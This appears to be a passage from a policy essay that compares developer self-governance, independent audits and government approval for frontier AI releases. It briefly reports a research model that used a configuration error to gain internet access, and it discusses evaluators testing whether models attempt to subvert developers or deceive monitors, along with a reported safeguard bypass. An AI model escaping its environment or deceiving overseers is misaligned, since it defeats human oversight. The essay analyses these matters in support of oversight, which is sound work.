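Even perfect enforcement wouldn't make a company pay for all the damage from the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn an extra $6 billion by launching early, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, or 1% of its value. The company would therefore expect to profit from launching early, even though the expected damage exceeds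 the extra profit. Sacks's argument works better for ordinary failures, which a company can afford to pay for, than for the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address.

### The decider profits from release

The main objection to leaving the decision with developers is that they make money from releasing models. A developer that launches before its rivals may win their customers, while other people bear much of the harm if the model is unsafe. So although the developer has the most information about the model, it also has a reason to interpret that information favourably.

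OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024 is an early example. An employee complained that the company had planned the launch before knowing whether it would be safe, according to البوابة التقنية's *تقرير* (2024), an Arabic summary of the Washington Post's reporting. One OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners on safety. Another representative, unnamed in the report, acknowledged that the safety review had been squeezed into one week.

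OpenAI has since rewritten its framework, added safety reviews before internal deployment, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. So GPT-4o is poor evidence of how the company tests models today. But requiring a report doesn't guarantee enough time to do the work behind it, and the company still controls the launch date.

Competition has also affected the frameworks themselves. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identified six developers whose frameworks explicitly or implicitly weighed a model's risk against the risk from competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's clause allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival had an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the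 overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Meta's threshold went further, covering only a model without which a particular catastrophe would not happen. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could both fall outside the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other.

These comparisons make some sense. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, stricter safeguards on another may accomplish little. But as Williams and colleagues point out, this assumes that the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. It also assumes that a company can assess a rival's model and safeguards, even though companies have trouble assessing their own.

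Accidents are harder to excuse this way, because each unsafe model adds to the danger. If five companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, even though each company could accurately say that its own model adds only a little to the risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Its original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous and that a company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place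 by itself.

Anthropic promises less under the new policy. It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. If the risk from rivals' models plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

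Critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi gave the company some credit for abandoning the commitment openly instead of quietly breaking it later, but concluded that it would now rely on arguments it found reasonable.

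Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would do more harm than good. If so, the case for leaving the decision with individual developers is weaker. A company could know that its model was dangerous and still feel unable to stop because its rivals wouldn't. Rules that bind all developers would address that problem better than any one company's good judgment.

### What the 2026 pauses show

Defenders of developer control can reply that developers don't always give in to commercial pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. It said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

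OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

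These pauses show that a developer can interrupt valuable work without a regulator's order. They are weaker evidence that it would do so whenever safety required it. Both followed security failures, and the first came after an attack that had already embarrassed the company and attracted official attention. By Sacks's own account, improving reliability at that point was good business. A danger that only the developer knew about, and that would mostly hurt other people, would be a harder test.

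The public also learns about the pauses a company announces, but not necessarily about the times when staff wanted a pause and executives refused. Without knowing how often executives refuse, outsiders cannot tell whether the announced pauses are typical.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood published the weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during their earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

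## The case for independent auditors

Supporters of independent auditing want outsiders to be able to check assurances like the one OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about its patches. The developer would still decide when to release a model, but outsiders would examine the developer's evidence and publish their findings.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for independent auditors in a September 2026 essay. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

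Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue at length for independent auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They distrust developers' assessments of themselves partly because of commercial pressure and partly because staff who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts. Publishing more wouldn't solve either problem, because some of the important evidence is rightly confidential and takes an expert to interpret. An auditor could read that evidence privately and publish a conclusion that other people can use.

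Audits might also strengthen Sacks's argument about liability, because they would record what a company had checked before a launch. Fortune (2026) published a related argument that insurers find it hard to sell cover against catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside source for judging those risks.

### Testing, verifying and auditing

People often call any outside look at a model an "audit", but it helps to distinguish between testing a model, verifying a claim and auditing. In the earlier hypothetical, a model solved 57 of 100 hacking tasks, just below a threshold of 60. An outside tester would give the model the tasks again, perhaps with ten attempts at each. A verifier would check whether a particular statement is true, such as "the released version has the filter we tested". An auditor would also examine the company, to find out who decided on a single attempt, whether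 staff followed the written release procedure, and whether they were already using a more dangerous version internally.

An audit can include the other two activities. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

A test can be very independent and still give the public little information. In 2026 AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini in a sealed computing environment. Google couldn't see the questions, so it couldn't prepare its model for them, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report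 and published no safety score, so customers learned nothing about how well Gemini did.

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four new evaluators, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. According to thezvi, it will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

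One clear case of attempted subversion would refute the third claim, but no ordinary sample of records could prove it. Suppose Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found nothing. If 0.1% of all sessions contained an attempt, the chance of missing every one would still be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, a million sessions would include 1,000 with an attempt. Apollo could conclude only that attempts are probably rarer than one in a thousand, which is useful but much weaker than "have not attempted".

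Checking claims also misses dangers about which the developer has claimed nothing, which is the main reason to audit the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but misjudges the risk the company poses. An auditor might examine the well-behaved flagship model while staff use a riskier one with wider permissions. The Hugging Face attack, which began with an unreleased model, shows how much this error could matter. A company might also make the same model more dangerous after the audit by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Or it might protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

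### What an auditor must see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At a low level, auditors take much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Length | What the auditor must see | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through a remote interface, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
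| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of several systems; samples of training data and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models; training data; detailed logs; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
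| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several separate teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

In the hypothetical case, an AAL-1 auditor would run private hacking tests and might get a score above 60. If not, the auditor could report only that a few weeks of testing had found no sign of the ability. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests, read the records of the release decision, and probably discover the single attempt. The auditor would also confirm that customers were getting the version that staff had tested. An AAL-3 auditor would follow the decision as the company made it. AAL-4 is for a developer that might keep a second, unfiltered model on hidden computers, or for a treaty whose parties don't trust one another.

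Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and thought the two levels might not be achievable before 2027 even with heavy investment. METR's arrangement with Anthropic already gives it much more access than a few weeks with a remote interface. But Reuters reported that Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits. METR therefore doesn't have the full view that AAL-3 requires.

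The four levels make it harder to pass off a brief test as a thorough audit, but they don't define what result is good enough. An AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a company had followed its safety framework, even if the framework was weak. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them, but AI developers still write many of their own standards.

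### The terms evaluators asked for

In his September essay, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also saw them as the way to verify any agreement to slow down. A developer that delays a model at great expense will want to know that its rivals are delaying theirs too, and none of them can take the others' word for it.

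Six days after Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, published its own conditions in a public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has since gained more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want every frontier developer to admit evaluators to examine its models, its practices and any serious incidents.

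Under the signatories' terms, a developer could not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator would have full editorial control and disclose its methods and the limits of its access. The signatories also want each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publicly disagree with one another or with the company's staff. That would help when the evidence is partly subjective, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, because readers who saw two evaluators reach different conclusions from the same evidence would know that the question was still open.

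A developer could still pay its evaluator an ordinary fee under these terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that such evaluators are independent at all, because they share funders and have ties to the industry.

On 14 October, METR added more specific terms, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Employees may be less candid with a manager in the room, and a report published months after a launch can't inform decisions about it. METR also wanted evaluators studying unreleased models to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quoted that passage and noted that OpenAI had acknowledged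 its arrangement with METR would be less expansive than METR's proposal.

METR's approach is more open-ended than Apollo's, because an evaluator with an employee's access can investigate something odd that no one had thought to make a claim about. Apollo's approach produces clearer answers, and a reader can tell which claims held up under testing. A developer could reasonably want both, and OpenAI has hired both organisations.

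### How far the bank comparison goes

Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors when it gave METR access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison describes the working arrangement well, because someone who is there every day sees records as staff create them and can ask follow-up questions before the people involved forget the answers.

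"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks, by contrast, have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

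Anthropic could fix that by admitting more people, but it can't give them the powers of a regulator. A bank in the United States does not choose its examiner and cannot turn one away. The examiner's agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove its executives. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If METR concludes that a launch is reckless, it can tell the company and, within the agreed limits, the public, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. The same objection applies to comparing embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, whom Bak-Coleman sees as their inspiration, because those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

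METR can and does publish its findings, whereas American bank examiners report in confidence and a bank generally may not reveal what they concluded. Since the case for auditing depends so much on informing the public, financial auditors are probably a better model for AI evaluators than bank examiners are. A listed company chooses and pays its auditor, but the law requires the audit, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, able to revoke an auditor's accreditation, but no such body oversees METR or Apollo.

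### What governments ask for so far

In late September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the companies' promises included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because the wording allows either, one signatory might invite auditors to examine the whole company while another hires a small firm for a narrow review.

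According to Reuters, the Accord is one page long and does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four evaluators as a way to meet its Accord commitments, and thezvi found that plausible.

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses what EU law calls systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. Signing is voluntary, but the Code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models began in August 2025. Since August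 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is mainly a duty to have models tested. The Code also asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't specify what that means. The paper reports that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. A developer could therefore formally comply with an evaluation too hurried to find much.

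Two California bills, as written in 2025, took different approaches. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer that chose to be certified could use its certificate as part of its defence if sued over an injury or damaged property. This would give developers a reason to seek review, but it would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to them. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, starting in 2027, and would let the public report them for misconduct. It would not itself require developers to hire an auditor.

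Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups with the transparency laws of California and New York. The article reports that Amodei no longer considers such measures enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, whether or not the developer agrees. The duties Anthropic (2026) proposed for developers that June included using outside evaluators.

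A developer has a good commercial reason to want compulsory audits. Audits take time and money, so a careful company that volunteers for them is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. The rival's models may also be the ones that most need checking.

### If the auditor can't stop a launch

Critics can fairly ask what an audit achieves if the company can release the model anyway. Apollo largely concedes this, writing that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

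Defenders reply that an auditor can change a launch without vetoing it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. Such fixes are valuable, though the GPT-5.5 case shows that outsiders can't always confirm them.

Buyers and insurers can also act on an audit. A government department could refuse to buy a model that hasn't been audited, and an insurer could charge the developer more or decline to cover it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. A company would then gain less by hiding a bad result, because the report would record its refusal to share the evidence.

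These replies work best for dangers that build up slowly or harm paying customers. A hospital can cancel its contract after a bad report, but cancelling comes too late if the model has already helped someone make a pathogen. Customers also have no contract to cancel when only the developer's staff use the dangerous model. Amodei seems to accept this limit. The Decoder reports that he wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe auditing as a complement to regulation.

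### When a clean report reassures too much

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation, a favourite project of people worried about human extinction from AI, has ended up helping the AI companies. This could happen if, for example, a company advertises a favourable report and its customers relax more than the evidence justifies.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and an audit would find such a flaw 40% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90), or about 6%, down from 10%. But if customers use the model twice as much because of the report, and the harm from a flaw grows in proportion to use, the expected harm is about 25% higher than without the audit. An audit that found 90% of flaws would cut the chance to about 1%, and the extra use would do much less damage.

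AI audits could easily be closer to the weaker kind. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as researchers move from single models to groups of agents working together.

Evaluators know that their work can give false comfort. METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* because some people had assumed it was conducting audits or providing meaningful oversight, and it wrote that it had not meant to claim either. Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assurance level and assumptions, and to expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a report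 on a model with a particular filter would expire the day the company removed the filter.

Expiry dates and stated limits are good protection for readers who check them, but many customers will see only that a model has passed an audit. The proposed vocabulary may not help these customers, because Brundage and colleagues call an AAL-1 review an audit while acknowledging that it would not count as one under some other industries' standards.

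## The case for government approval

Supporters of government approval would give a public authority the power, which auditors lack, to refuse the launch of at least the most dangerous models.

Supporters' main argument for government approval is about consent. Someone who buys a risky product has agreed to the risk and gets something in return. But if a model helps an attacker shut down a hospital, the patients may never have used the model or heard of the company behind it. A chief executive can't accept that risk on their behalf. An elected government has a better claim to accept it, because it answers to the patients as well as to the company's customers, and voters can replace it.

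Approval would also bind every developer at once, which would remove much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, although it wouldn't reach developers abroad.

### How drug and aircraft approval work

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company submits its plans before it first gives the drug to people, and the FDA then has 30 days to object. After the trials, FDA scientists examine the data, and the agency keeps the drug off the market if the evidence is too weak.

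That default would matter a great deal for AI because test results are often inconclusive, as they were for the hypothetical model that scored 57 against a threshold of 60. The launch would wait if the developer had to prove that the model was safe enough, but it would go ahead on the same evidence if the government had to prove that the model was dangerous.

Aircraft approval is a less reassuring example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes its safety standards, and a manufacturer must show that a new design meets them before an airliner can carry passengers. But the FAA relies on the manufacturers' own employees for much of the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's flight-control software from the FAA, which left the agency without the knowledge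 it needed to use its power to refuse approval.

AI has no equivalent of the FAA's standards. Semafor points out that flying became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress, and that few people expect anyone to certify an AI model as "safe" when every industry uses the technology differently. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. People who fear losing control of AI altogether think learning from disasters would be too dangerous with AI. If they are right, the case for approval before release is stronger, but officials would have to write their standards without the kind of experience that makes the FAA's standards good.

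### The June order and its 30 days

The United States came closer to government approval in 2026 than you would expect from its laws. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

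Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no period between this limited release and the public launch, and it covers only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control.

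Developers can decline all of this. Under section 3(c), officials can't treat the order's provisions on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. OpenAI agreed to the government's request within days, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*. But Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that people in the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

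### Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different law. It sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public and has some safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone.

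CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to go further than the order required to be sure of complying. This is plausible, because a company with a huge public service rarely knows each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI companies to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality.

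The directive was legally binding, but it rested on national security powers over exports, not on any safety standard for AI models. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

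Anthropic also said that American and British government testers had taken part in thousands of hours of red-teaming before the launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was describing its own product, and outsiders have little to check its claims against because, by the company's account, the government gave only verbal evidence.

Even so, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted the power to come from a statute and the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

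On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed it to bring back Mythos 5 for some "trusted" American organisations. Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that officials were close to letting Fable 5 return too, perhaps within a week. Officials were now deciding who could use a new AI model, although no law required a licence for one.

### OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan calls it the first time the US government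 had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

Two days later OpenAI announced a limited release to vetted partners and said it had shared the partners' details with the authorities. It called the limited release a short-term step towards wider availability, and said this level of government control should not become permanent. Altman conceded that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

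Neither report mentions a legal order or an explicit threat. But OpenAI responded less than two weeks after a directive had led a rival to take its best models offline, and it would need officials' goodwill for later launches. These circumstances help explain why the company agreed to terms it disliked, though they don't prove that anyone meant to intimidate it.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks the voluntary label is misleading. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that the June order had created an involuntary licensing system, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration.

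Ball has a connection with OpenAI, one of the companies affected. On 18 June, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team there, working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his start date as 6 July. He published the essay between those dates, while GPT-5.6 was awaiting wider release, and stated at the top that it was neither an official nor an unofficial view of OpenAI.

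His interest in the matter is a reason for caution, but other evidence supports his point about the missing criteria. The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to a law firm's summary of the order (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Officials intervened over all three models weeks before that deadline.

### A framework the public can't read

The White House has since said that it talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating cyber risks, but that it doesn't plan to publish the details. Semafor, which reported this, also cited Politico's account that the vetting would cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones.

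Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn from them. Semafor adds that the government may mainly want early warning of new hacking abilities, which it would keep private anyway. But Trump's order classifies only the testing process. It doesn't require officials to hide how long a review takes, who can appeal, or what a developer must do after a bad result. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warned that officials might be able to widen or narrow their review without telling the public.

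The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and the government handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. The public can demand the criteria under freedom of information law, but by mid-September this had produced little more than the names of two officials involved.

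### Who does the government's work

The obvious body to run a technical review is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models with developers' permission. Ball wrote that the administration hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days. He added that the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos and could not even talk to other agencies.

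This account comes from one critic, who says he heard about the stop-work order from others. If it is accurate, the government was restricting access to the most capable models while sidelining its own specialists in testing them. The NSA knows a lot about hacking, so it could partly replace those specialists in testing for cyber risks. It is less clearly qualified to judge whether a model might help make a pathogen or deceive its developer.

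In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology programmes, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

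The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. At the meeting, its members commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. They did warn companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One member, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents.

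On 3 December, officials and the companies that had signed the White House Accord met and agreed on some deadlines. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines put pressure on the companies but aren't legally binding, because the Accord is still voluntary.

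Clayton has rejected a pause and argues that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with AI's harms. He also compares his approach with early aviation policy: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said in an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison only partly supports his position, because an airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate, and Congress removed promoting aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, after a fatal crash led people to doubt that one agency could do both jobs.

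### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed federal proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require large developers to report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess these developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

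The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the power would cover development and internal use as well as release. It could have applied to the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. But developers wouldn't need permission in advance, and the secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, which an inconclusive score like 57 would hardly establish.

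Other bills differ mainly in when the government could step in. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and would allow the homeland security secretary to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

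None of these is law. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. Trahan's office had said that the original bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again.

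Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI and could veto a bill. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but Wiblin thinks this much Republican support is unlikely at today's level of concern, unless supporters weaken the rules so much that they lose most of their value. He is more hopeful about incident reporting, whistleblower protection and possibly kill switches.

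### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute has become one of the most respected outside testers, though it has no power to block a release. That may help it, because a developer risks less by showing problems to a tester that can't stop the launch. But the institute depends on developers for access, and it couldn't make OpenAI wait for it to test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

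The European Commission has more power and uses a more conventional legal process. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers under the AI Act, demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and the developer can challenge those decisions in court. Anthropic asked for something similar after the Fable 5 directive. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a launch, and one that disliked the Commission's demands could keep its model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere.

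| Authority | Must the developer get approval first? | Can the authority stop a release? | What about use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under the June order | No | No, though export controls let the government cut off foreign users | Agencies can examine an unreleased model if the developer agrees |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | It can examine an unreleased model if the developer agrees |
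| European Commission | No | Yes, within the EU | Restricting sales would not stop it |
| US commerce secretary under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent | The secretary could suspend it |
| FDA, for new drugs | Yes | Yes | The agency can object before the first trial on people |

### Secret criteria and political favour

In June Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI received a request. Outsiders can't tell whether the difference was due to the models or to how well each company got on with the administration. There may be a good explanation, since hundreds of millions of people could already use Fable 5, by Anthropic's count, whereas OpenAI hadn't yet launched GPT-5.6, so officials had less to undo in OpenAI's case. Secret criteria make favouritism easier to hide and prevent honest officials from proving they acted fairly.

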